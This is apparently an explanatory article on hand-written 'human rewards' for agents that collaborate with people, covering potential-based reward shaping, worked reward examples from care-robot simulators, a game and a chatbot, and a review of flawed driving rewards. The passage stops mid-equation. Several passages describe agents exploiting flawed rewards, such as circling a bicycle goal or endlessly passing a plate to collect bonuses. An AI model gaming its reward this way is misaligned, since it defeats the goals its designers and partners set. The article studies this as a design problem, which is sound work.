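# Hand-designed human rewards for collaborative agents: why they depend on domain expertise, and the alternatives

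## Reward functions, reward shaping and a partner's goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to build agents that play Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 at the level of expert humans. Most of these agents pursue a single goal, usually winning. But a person working alongside an agent (the partner) has their own goals in the task, and an agent that only tries to win may ignore those goals or get in the partner's way. One common answer is to hand-write a second reward, called a human reward, that scores how well the partner is doing by their own goals, and to train the agent on both rewards together. Writing a human reward that produces helpful behaviour takes knowledge of the task, and researchers have looked for ways to reduce how much is needed.

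### How an agent learns from reward

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it goes on to receive, with later ones discounted:

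G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it comes on the first step, 9 on the second and 7.29 on the fourth. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, which researchers call the optimal policy.

A reward function therefore ranks behaviour, and the ranking can surprise the person who wrote it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks it above the parked car, although most passengers would prefer to stay parked.

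To improve a policy, a learning algorithm has to work out which actions did better than usual. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage of the action is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If a state is worth 5 on average and one action leads to an expected 7, that action has an advantage of 2, and many algorithms will make it more likely. V(s) serves as a baseline, and subtracting it means the algorithm learns only from the difference the action makes.

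Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions produced a reward. It is hardest when rewards are sparse. A chess program that receives a single reward at the end of the game has to divide it among forty moves, most of which had little to do with the result. A second actor makes the problem harder because the algorithm must also work out whose actions produced the reward.

### One coin, two rewards

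*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example to distinguish task rewards from human rewards. An agent and a person stand on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move, and their shared task is to get a coin. The agent can push the obstacle to the person's side, walk through and take the coin, or pull the obstacle to its own side so that the person can take the coin. A task reward based only on whether the coin is obtained is the same in both cases, but the person may well prefer the second. A human reward captures that preference because it is given only when the person takes the coin.

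Gao and colleagues write the combined objective as

J = V(s) + α·V_H(s) = expected value of (G + α·G_H),

where G is the discounted sum of task rewards, G_H is the discounted sum of human rewards, and α sets how much the human return counts. During training the agent follows the matching sum of advantages, A + α·A_H.

As a hypothetical example of how α affects behaviour, suppose the coin carries a task reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and the agent can take the coin on the third step. Its return is then 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it makes way for the partner, the partner takes the coin one step later, and the task return falls to 7.29. On the task reward alone, taking the coin is the best policy, solely because making way adds a step of delay. Now add a human reward of 10, weighted by α, for the partner taking the coin. Making way is then worth 7.29 × (1 + α), which exceeds 8.1 when α is above about 0.11.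 Below that threshold, the human reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

This formula takes the partner's goals as given. Gao and colleagues allow for explicit goals, such as collecting coins or staying safe, and for implicit ones that someone would have to infer from human feedback, but their work concerns training an agent once those goals have numerical values, which someone still has to supply. The sum also has a flaw even if those values are right. If the partner can reach the coin unaided, G_H gives the agent the full reward for standing still.

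### Shaping with a potential

Designers were adding terms to rewards long before they worried about partners, mostly to speed up learning. An agent that receives no reward until the end of a long task has little to learn from at first, so designers add smaller rewards for signs of progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for heading towards its goal but not penalising it for heading away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

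Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each reward the discounted change in that score:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the state it enters. Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides named after the paper they explain, compares a plain bonus with shaping based on potentials. The example is a short chain of states leading to a goal with a reward of 100, where each move has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. With a plain bonus of 3 for every forward move, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and by repeating this long enough it can collect more than the goal's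 reward. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the chain, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back gives −4, so going forward and back loses 2, the same as without shaping.

The general proof takes a few lines, which Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, set out in full. Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaped return G′ is the original return plus the discounted added terms:

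G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiply out the brackets:

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The return changes by an amount that depends only on the starting state, not on the agent's actions, so whichever policy had the higher return before still does.

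A simplified version of the coin scene illustrates this with three states: the obstacle blocks the way, the way is open, and someone has taken the coin, which ends the task. Their potentials are 2, 5 and 0, respectively, with γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 10 for taking the coin. Shaping adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 for opening the way, 0 − 5 = −5 for taking the coin, and 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 for closing the way again. The table discounts each amount according to the step on which it occurs.

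| What happens | Original return | Added terms, discounted | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the way, take the coin | 9 | 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 | 7 |
| Open, close, open again, take the coin | 7.29 | 2.5 − 2.88 + 2.025 − 3.645 = −2 | 5.29 |
| Leave the way blocked for ever | 0 | −0.2 − 0.18 − 0.162 − … = −2 | −2 |

All three returns fall by 2, the potential of the starting state, so the gap between the direct route and the dithering one stays at 1.71.

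The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. If the task ends after T steps, the added terms sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). Setting the potential of every end state to zero, as in the table, removes the first of these terms, which otherwise has nothing to cancel against. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all behaviours, good and bad, exactly when those behaviours share the same distribution of starting states. Ng, Harada and Russell show that the only other change that is safe in general is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. For any other kind of added term, there are tasks in which the agent ends up with a worse policy.

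Designers still have to choose the potential. A natural choice is an estimate of how well the agent can do from each state. In one of the test problems that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of -1 per step and its moves succeed 80% of the time, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Potentials like this one cut learning time substantially. A good potential is harder to find in more complex settings with several agents, and Urgun and Gungor (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* that the guarantee does not make finding one easier. A poor potential slows learning but does not change which policy is best.

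### A bonus for handing things over

Someone designing a helpful agent for a shared kitchen might give it a bonus of 1 point each time it hands its partner a plate. If the agent then steps back, the partner serves a dish on the next step, which earns a task reward of 4 and ends the task. If the agent instead holds out its hand, the partner gives the plate back.

With γ = 0.9, handing over the plate and stepping back is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Passing the plate back and forth forever earns 1 point every second step, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the agent does better by never letting the partner serve. With γ = 0.99, endless passing is worth about 50 and handing over the plate about 5. Without the bonus, endless passing is worth nothing and serving is worth 3.6 at γ = 0.9, so the bonus reverses the ranking.

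A potential would have prevented this. Suppose the potential is 1 when the partner holds the plate and 0 in every other state. With a discount factor of 0.9, handing the plate over adds 0.9 to the reward and taking it back on the next step adds −1, so the discounted sum is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The agent gains nothing by passing the plate back and forth, however many times it does so. Over the whole task, it also gains nothing from handing the plate over once.

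### An indifferent agent stays indifferent

That last point is a serious limit for anyone who wants a considerate agent. In the coin scene with its original numbers, taking the coin was worth 8.1 to the agent and making way was worth 7.29. A designer might try to reverse this order with potential-based shaping, giving a potential of 10 to the state in which the partner has the coin and 0 to all other states. When the partner takes the coin, the agent receives a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the world then stays in that state, the added term on every later step is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Discounted to the moment of the bonus, these penalties add up to −9 and cancel it. Taking the coin remains the best policy, and would even with a potential of 1,000.

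The designer could end the task when someone takes the coin and leave the final potential at 10. Then the later deductions never happen, the leftover term remains, and the agent does make way. But that leftover term is a human reward, and the theorem no longer covers it. This is almost true by definition, since an addition to the reward that changes the best policy cannot also leave it unchanged.

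Potential-based shaping also leaves the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), unchanged because, as Klassen notes, it lowers both terms by exactly Φ(s) for every policy. If making way had a negative advantage under the task reward, it has the same negative advantage under the shaped reward.

Garrido-Merchán makes the same distinction, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does. If each player instead receives the sum of both players' rewards, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, a mixed outcome 4 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating gives a higher reward whatever the other player does. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be the right engineering decision,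 but insists that the designer report it as "a change to the problem" and not as a faster way to solve the old one.

The combined objective G + α·G_H is a change of this kind. Shaping adds terms so that the agent learns faster, and its potential-based form is proven to leave the goal unchanged. Reshaping a human reward means rewriting its terms, weights or conditions until the agent helps as intended. Because reshaping is meant to change which policy is best, no such proof can guarantee the result, and Gao and colleagues note that it relies heavily on domain knowledge and expertise. A designer can do both by first writing the combined objective and then adding a potential to speed up training, but the potential will preserve any mistakes in that objective.

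### Choosing between equally good policies

Helping may often leave the agent's return unchanged. Suppose the partner can reach the coin just as fast as the agent, so that both routes have a return of 8.1. Under the theorem, both routes remain optimal, but it doesn't determine which one the agent settles into. Perhaps a potential could lead the agent to choose the route that helps the partner.

Potential-based shaping can, up to a point, steer an agent toward behavior that suits its partner. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with this shaping learns exactly as an unshaped agent would if its initial estimates of Q(s, a) were higher by Φ(s). The two agents make the same updates from the same experience, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. If the potential is high in states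 where the partner's way is open, the agent will try a route through those states early and may keep to it if it works.

This early influence fades, however, as the agent gains experience of both routes and its estimates approach the true values, which are equal. After that, the choice depends on chance and on how the algorithm breaks ties. The effect also depends on details unrelated to the partner, such as the initial Q-values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent on a 25-by-25 grid has a shaping potential equal to the true optimal value of each state. This potential should be ideal, but how quickly the agent learned still depended on the initial Q-values. The best action in every state has a shaped value of exactly zero, so it does not stand out from untried actions if they also start at zero.

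The larger difficulty is that exact ties are rare. In the coin scene, a single step of delay broke the tie, and no potential can make up for that step. Real help also tends to involve a tradeoff. In Gao and colleagues' tests in the online game Honor of Kings, people won slightly fewer matches with the agent trained to help them. Tie-breaking covers only the cases where being considerate doesn't lower the agent's reward, and a partner will often need help in other cases.

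### When several agents learn at once

A stronger objection is that the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell concerns one learner in a fixed world. When two agents learn together, each one's best policy depends on what the other does, and there may be no single best outcome for reward shaping to preserve. The usual target is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent can do better by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, some much better than others.

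Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to this setting. If all the other agents' policies are fixed, the proof above applies to the remaining agent. Shaping shifts each of its returns by the same constant, so its best replies stay the same. Since this is true of every agent, the shaped game has exactly the same equilibria as the original. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse, that any shaping term without the potential-based form may change the equilibria of some game.

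The equilibria stay the same, but the one the agents reach may change. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents receive 10 if they then pick matching actions and −10 if they do not. Both the safe branch and successful matching are equilibria. Mismatching is not, because the first agent would do better by playing safe. They trained pairs of agents for 100,000 rounds and repeated each experiment 100 times.

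| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours mismatching | Matching in about 0%; they settled on the safe branch |
| Plain bonuses that favour mismatching | Mismatching, at −10 each time |

The last two rows show the difference the guarantee makes. A badly chosen potential steered the agents away from the best outcome, but they still reached another equilibrium of the original game, with a payoff of 9 instead of 10. Plain bonuses of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching led them to an outcome that no sensible pair would choose.

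So shaping can lead a pair of learners to a better joint outcome, which would benefit the partner. An older experiment suggests that this does not amount to making an agent considerate. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, let agents play the prisoner's dilemma described above for 40,000 rounds at a time, with the previous round's choices as the state. They shaped one agent with potentials derived from a cooperative strategy. Against another learner, this helped the pair reach cooperation more dependably. In the worst quarter of runs, two ordinary learners had an average payoff of 1.5 or less, and with one shaped learner that threshold rose to about 2.25. Shaping made hardly any difference in typical runs.

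Babes and colleagues then paired the shaped agent with a player that always cooperates. The agent averaged 3.965 out of a possible 4, the same as an unshaped agent. To score that high, it had to defect in more than 96% of rounds, leaving its partner about a tenth of a point per round. The potentials had made the agent cooperate only where cooperation served its own reward. The experimenters considered this a success because they wanted an agent that could exploit a fixed opponent, but anyone building an assistant would want to avoid this outcome.

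The objection is even weaker in the setting studied by Gao and colleagues, who hold the partner's policy fixed while the agent trains. A partner who does not change is mathematically part of the environment, so the agent is a single learner in a fixed world. There is no choice of equilibrium for shaping to influence, and the original theorem applies in full. Real people do adapt to the agents they work with, so shaping may regain some influence after training, but the designer would be relying on the person to learn how to get a better outcome.

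Changing the reward itself works more directly. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied games in which two players can hunt a stag together for a high payoff or forage alone for a safe one, and a player who turns up to hunt alone does badly. They gave one or both agents the reward

(1 − a) × own reward + a × partner's reward,

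where a runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (selfless). Suppose that hunting together pays 2, foraging pays 1 whatever the other player does, and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it puts the chance that its partner will hunt at 75% or more. With a = 0.5 the threshold drops to 37.5%, because the agent now also counts what its partner loses when it stays at home. In their simulations a single agent of this kind did almost as much for the pair as two, and it often ended up with a higher payoff of its own.

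Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that when a is close to 1, an agent may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair. Keeping a at or below 0.5 at least ensures that the agent gives up some of its own payoff only when its partner gains more than it loses. In the combined objective G + α·G_H, this limit corresponds to α = 1. The limit makes sense only if the two rewards are in the same units, as the payoffs of a stag hunt are. A hand-written human reward has no natural unit, so its designers must decide how many points a coin, a rescue or a moment of glory is worth to the partner before they can choose α meaningfully.

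## What a hand-written human reward contains

Designers had to set numbers like these for robots that feed and wash people, for teammates in an online game and for chatbots. The published rewards depend on many small judgements about the task, and some terms have effects that readers would not expect from their names.

### Seven penalties for a robot carer

Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, built a simulator in which a robot helps a disabled person with six everyday tasks: scratching an itch, drinking, eating, dressing, washing in bed and moving an arm. The task reward scores progress, such as food reaching the mouth. The human reward is a sum of seven penalties:

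r_H = −(a₁w₁C₁ + a₂w₂C₂ + … + a₇w₇C₇)

Each C is a measured cost and each w is its weight. Each a is a switch that the designer sets to 1 if the penalty applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't. The simulator adds r_H to the task reward at every step.

| What the penalty measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hand or tool | 0.25 |
| Force on the body away from the target | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
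| Food or water spilled on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1.0 |
| Clothing pressing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour. The limit applies only near the target, because scratching an itch requires pressing on it. Pressure from large tools has its own term because a robot that lifts someone's arm has to apply a large force, which is acceptable if it is spread over a wide area. Choosing which terms to switch on for each task takes similar knowledge. *DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) reused the itch-scratching task and kept only the penalties for speed, force away from the target and high force near it, dropping the four that concern food, clothing and large tools.

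The speed penalty shows how much the form of a term can matter. It adds the speeds of the left and right hands, and for a one-armed robot the formula counts the single arm twice. A one-armed robot moving its arm at v metres per second therefore loses 0.25 × 2v = 0.5v at each step. At 0.2 metres per second, that is 0.1 per step, or 20 points over a full 20-second trial of 200 steps. A two-armed robot that moves only one arm loses half as much for the same movement. This difference matters because Erickson and colleagues compared their robots by total reward.

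This term, which they describe as a penalty for high speeds, deducts 5 points per metre at any speed before discounting, because a slower movement takes more steps. Moving the arm one metre at 0.1 metres per second takes 100 steps at 0.05 points each, and at 0.5 metres per second it takes 20 steps at 0.25 points each. The penalty therefore discourages detours but gives the robot almost no reason to slow down. Squaring the speed would have made the total penalty for the faster movement five times as large as for the slower one.

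The weights also imply trade-offs between different kinds of discomfort. Erickson and colleagues give the exact formulas for the other costs only in their source code, so this example assumes that the force costs rise by 1 for each newton and the spill cost by 1 for each of the small balls that stand for food and water. One spilled ball then lowers the human reward by 1 point, as does 20 centimetres of movement by a one-armed robot, or pressing on the wrong part of the body with 10 newtons for a second. If a robot could avoid spilling a ball only by taking a 30-centimetre detour, spilling it would give the higher human reward.

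These amounts matter only in relation to the task reward. When the simulated person held still, the four robots averaged between 84 and 109 points per trial at feeding, so the penalty for a spilled ball is around 1% of a typical total. The robot also loses the reward for getting that ball into the mouth. Someone who has to sit in a stained shirt until a carer comes might set the penalty higher. Erickson and colleagues don't explain how they derived any of the seven weights.

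Even a penalty aimed at the right harm may not prevent it. In the arm-moving task, the trained robots often lifted the person's arm with the thin edge of the tool, which pressed hard on the skin. This brought a large penalty, as intended, but the robots didn't learn a gentler method that worked. The best robot succeeded in 8% of trials.

### A preferred range instead of a limit

A human reward made up only of penalties can never rise above zero, and a robot that stays still and touches nobody scores a perfect zero. Only the task reward gives it a reason to help. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, took a different approach in a newer simulator, which they revised in 2026. Its five tasks are scratching, washing, feeding, brushing teeth and moving an arm. The robot earns points for keeping its speed and force within ranges that the simulated person prefers. For a speed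 or force x, the score is

1 if x lies within the range, and exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²) otherwise,

where c is the middle of the range and w is half its width.

The default range for force is 1.5 to 3.5 newtons. A force of 3 newtons scores 1, 4 newtons scores 0.32 and 5 newtons scores 0.04. No contact also scores 0.04, so a robot can no longer do well by staying away. In Assistive Gym, by contrast, pressing on an itch with 5 newtons incurs no force penalty because the limit is 10 newtons. Two groups of specialists who modelled the same task thus differed widely on how hard a robot should press.

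The default range for speed is 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second, which rewards the robot for moving slowly. But the speed score doesn't depend on where the robot is. A robot waving its tool in empty air at 0.1 metres per second earns the full score, and the designers rely on the other rewards to bring it to the person.

Another term discourages poking. The simulator counts a new touch whenever the contact force rises from below 0.1 newtons to 0.1 or more, and it deducts points for each touch after the first. Designing this term requires knowing that people usually prefer one sustained contact to many short ones when being scratched or washed. A robot that pats someone dry would need the opposite rule.

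Hinckeldey and colleagues also address the problem of units by giving the preferences a fixed budget, B, for each step. They divide it in proportion to the weights for speed, force and the efficiency of the robot's actions. If speed has a weight of 2 and the others have weights of 1, speed can earn up to half of B. Doubling all three weights changes nothing, so a designer cannot accidentally make the preferences outweigh the task reward by choosing large weights. They add the touch penalty separately, with a default weight of −0.03. If the other three weights add up to 1, each new touch subtracts 3% of one step's budget.

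The designer still has to choose the budget. Hinckeldey and colleagues set it at 40 to 50% of the maximum reward per step, but the maximum returns they list show that the two percentages are shares of different totals. For scratching, the task and the preferences can each earn 1,000 points per trial, so preferences make up 50% of the combined maximum. The split for washing is the same. For feeding, the task can earn 4,700 points and the preferences 1,880, which is 40% of the task reward but only 29% of the combined maximum. The same proportions hold for brushing teeth and moving an arm.

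Feeding also shows how a general preference can conflict with a particular task. The task reward for contact with the mouth is highest at 1 newton, but with the default range that force gets a preference score of only 0.32. At 1.5 newtons, the robot gets the full preference score and still earns 91% of the maximum for that part of the task reward, so it has a reason to press 50% harder than the task calls for.

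### What players want and what a game can count

In both simulators, the designers decided what a person receiving care would want. Gao and colleagues instead began by surveying 30 experienced players of Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Half of the players ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. Each could vote for up to five of eight listed goals and could add others. A high MVP score, the game's rating of how valuable a player has been, got the most votes, ahead of winning the match. The other goals in the top five were high participation, more highlights and more resources.

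Gao and colleagues then turned the four goals other than winning into nine items that the game can measure.

| Players' goal | Item in the human reward | Weight | Also in the task reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High MVP score | Killing an enemy hero | 1 | Yes |
| | Being killed | −1 | Yes |
| | Assisting in a kill | 1 | Yes |
| | Attacking an enemy hero | 0.3 | Yes |
| | Health, to the fourth power | 3 | Yes |
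| High participation | Share of players taking part in a team fight | 1 | No |
| More highlights | Killing two or more enemies in quick succession | 2 | No |
| More resources | Getting a red or blue buff, a temporary boost | 1 | No |
| | Getting a health cake, which restores health | 1 | No |

The designers chose the items and weights for the goals that the players had picked. "More kills" and "fewer deaths" were separate survey options and neither made the top five, but both are in the reward as parts of the MVP score. A player who voted for more resources may have been thinking of gold, which is only in the task reward.

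If health is measured as a share of the maximum, raising it to the fourth power makes the item worth 3 points at full health, 1.97 at 90% and 0.19 at half. Restoring a partner from 90% to full health adds about 1.03 points, slightly more than a kill, while healing a partner from 20% to 30% adds only 0.02. Healing therefore earns the least reward when the partner is closest to death, although the separate penalty for dying partly offsets this. With a fourth root instead, healing from 90% to full would add 0.08 points and healing from 20% to 30% would add 0.21. A designer would need to know the game well to judge which exponent is better.

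The five items that appear in both rewards have the same weights, but the human reward is then multiplied by α, which Gao and colleagues set to 2. Suppose the task reward counts what the agent's hero does and the human reward counts what the partner's hero does. If the agent makes a kill and the partner assists, the agent earns 1 for the kill and 2 for the assist. If they swap roles, it earns 2 for the partner's kill and 1 for its assist. The total is 3 either way, so these items give the agent no reason to leave the final blow to its partner. The highlight item can give it one, but only when the partner is about to make several kills in a row.

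A double kill by the partner earns a highlight bonus of 2, which α doubles to 4. Before discounting, that equals the task reward's weight for destroying the enemy's base, which wins the match. The two kills also earn their own points. Players who rank their MVP score above victory might accept that weighting, but the survey didn't cover it. Gao and colleagues chose α by testing several values with a simulated partner. Larger values helped the partner reach more of the goals but made the team lose more matches, and when α was too large, the partner's MVP score fell too.

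### Scoring a conversation

A chatbot's partner has no health bar, and a good reply may not prove useful until several turns later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a language model to work with a user over a whole conversation. They score each possible reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, with a second language model playing the user, and averaging the reward for the resulting conversations. That reward has three terms:

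R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and the reward uses their number as a proxy for how much the user has to read and write. λ sets the penalty for each token. Another language model rates interactivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

Designers have to define task success separately for each kind of work. In mathematics, it means a correct final answer, and in programming, code that passes its tests. For writing, Wu and colleagues used 100 published articles as the documents that simulated users had in mind, and scored each result with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of one text matches another. This works in a simulation because the designers know what the user is trying to write. A real user usually has no finished article to compare with, and a user persuaded to take a better approach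 would get a lower score for departing from the original.

The length penalty has a cap so it can't outweigh the rest of the reward. If λ were 0.0005 per token, a 1,000-token conversation would lose 0.5 points, and conversations of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens would both lose 1. Beyond the cap, the reward gives the model no incentive to save the user's time, so choosing λ requires knowing how long a useful conversation normally is.

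Because the terms have no weights apart from λ, a term that varies more has more influence on the reward. In the writing task, one version of the trained model raised the BLEU score from 0.322 to 0.368 and interactivity from 0.46 to 0.92. If the training reward used the same scales, interactivity contributed about ten times as much to the improvement as task success did. The gap was smaller in programming and mathematics, but interactivity still rose more. Much of this reward therefore depends on how the judge rates interactivity, using instructions that someone had to write.

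The reward produced a more helpful assistant. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write documents with either their model or one trained more conventionally. Average satisfaction was 17.6% higher with their model, and people spent 10.4% less time. A short list of rough measures can thus improve the average user's experience, at least when the designers choose measures that suit the work.

### Which terms carry over

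| Reward | What it counts for the partner | What it counts against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Erickson and colleagues | Nothing beyond the task reward | Speed, force, pressure, spills |
| Hinckeldey and colleagues | Speed and force in the preferred range | Repeated touches |
| Gao and colleagues | Kills, assists, health, highlights, resources | The partner's deaths |
| Wu and colleagues | Task success, interactivity | Length of the conversation |

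No item appears in all four rewards. Both simulators of physical care include force and speed, but with different formulas and numbers, and these items have no obvious meaning outside physical care. Highlights might carry over to another fighting game, and a length penalty to another chatbot.

The most general idea is that help shouldn't be a burden. A robot can press too hard and a chatbot can write too much, so a useful first question for a designer in a new field is what the agent might do too much of. The Honor of Kings reward has no term for this, so its human reward wouldn't penalize an agent for crowding its partner or following them everywhere, as long as the partner's score didn't drop.

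These rewards also don't cleanly separate the partner's wishes from the task. Five of the nine items in Honor of Kings appear in both the task reward and the human reward. In Assistive Gym, the task reward for scratching favours forces below 10 newtons, and the human reward penalises forces above 10. In Assistax, the task reward for scratching aims for 3 newtons and 0.1 metres per second, both inside the default preferred ranges. Doubling the weight on gentleness in the human reward therefore doesn't make gentleness twice as important, because part of its influence comes from the task reward.

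### One list for every partner

Assistive Gym varies the simulated person's body but not their preferences. Each person has a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement, and a weak joint may have as little as a quarter of its normal strength, but the same seven weights apply to everyone. In some experiments, Erickson and colleagues also trained the simulated person to move and help the robot, using the same combined reward for both, so the person's preferences about care can't differ from the designer's. Liang and colleagues let the itch move along the arm during a trial but kept the person's dislike of speed and force fixed.

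Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, argue that people's preferences are hard to put into words and differ from person to person. They kept three kinds of penalty from Assistive Gym, for spills, stray force and high force, and gave each simulated user different weights, so one user might mind spills most while another might mind being pressed. But no set of weights on those three penalties can express the preference of someone who mainly wants the robot to wait until they have finished chewing.

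The Honor of Kings survey has a similar limit because it combined 30 people's votes into one list, which the agent applies to every partner. A player who cares only about winning gets an agent that gives highlights the same weight as it would for anyone else. CollabLLM applies the same standard of interactivity to users who enjoy being asked questions and users who find them tiresome. Some users can be worse off even if average satisfaction rises.

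None of the four rewards has a term for whether the partner wanted help. Someone recovering from an injury may prefer to lift the spoon themselves, even if they spill more. The Assistive Gym reward would penalize the robot for the extra spills without giving it any credit for the person's satisfaction at managing alone. A designer could add a term for independence, but its right weight would differ between patients and might change as each one recovered.

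Assistax accounts for individual preferences the most, since each simulated person can have their own ranges and weights. The lower end of the preferred force range varies between 1 and 2 newtons, and the upper end can be as high as 5, so the model can't represent someone with very sensitive skin who wants less than 1 newton. The simulator also gives the robot each person's ranges and weights directly, as seven numbers, which someone would first have to find out for a real person.

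## How reliably experts write reward functions

A designer who knew a person's preferences exactly would still have to turn them into numbers that lead to the right behaviour. Researchers have mostly studied how well specialists do this in single-agent tasks, and mistakes are common even there. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for revising rewards, describes the manual process as laborious and error-prone even for experts. Many experts also get little practice at writing rewards. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research uses standard test problems that come with a reward already written.

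### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten in depth and wrote to the authors for missing details. They drew up eight checks to find flaws in the rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

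| What the check looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are safe | Hints in at least 13 of 19 papers |
| A ranking of behaviours that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn | No blatant ones |
| Outcomes missing from the reward | No count |
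| Outcomes counted twice | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| An incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

The hints included bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Good driving usually involves keeping to a lane, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from giving an erratic pedestrian more room. One team noticed that its cars never took the best line through a bend because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Potential-based shaping would have avoided this kind of harm, because it guarantees that the added rewards don't change which behaviour is optimal. None of the eight papers with hints that Knox and colleagues studied in depth discussed this guarantee or any other.

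The second check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash a higher return, because the points for progress outweighed the penalty for the collision.

All eight teams that described their process wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, watched the result, and adjusted the reward until the driving looked acceptable. This probably explains why the rewards had no blatant loopholes, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles. But the final weights may partly compensate for quirks of the algorithm or of a short training run, and designers then use them in settings where they haven't been tested.

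Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward after watching an agent. The designer may be tuning a shaping term that is separate from the real reward, or may have learned something new about what the task requires. The second reason covers some changes to human rewards, such as adding a penalty for crowding after seeing an agent crowd its partner and realising that people dislike it. It does not cover halving a weight because the agent then learns faster, since the new weight carries no information about the partner.

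The human rewards in the previous section show two of the warning signs. The Honor of Kings agent's reward counts some items twice, and none of the rewards accounts for whether the partner wanted help.

### How many crashes a reward allows

The driving example from the first section, with returns of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, shows how to check a reward's tolerance of risk. For a crash rate of q, the expected return is

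10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q,

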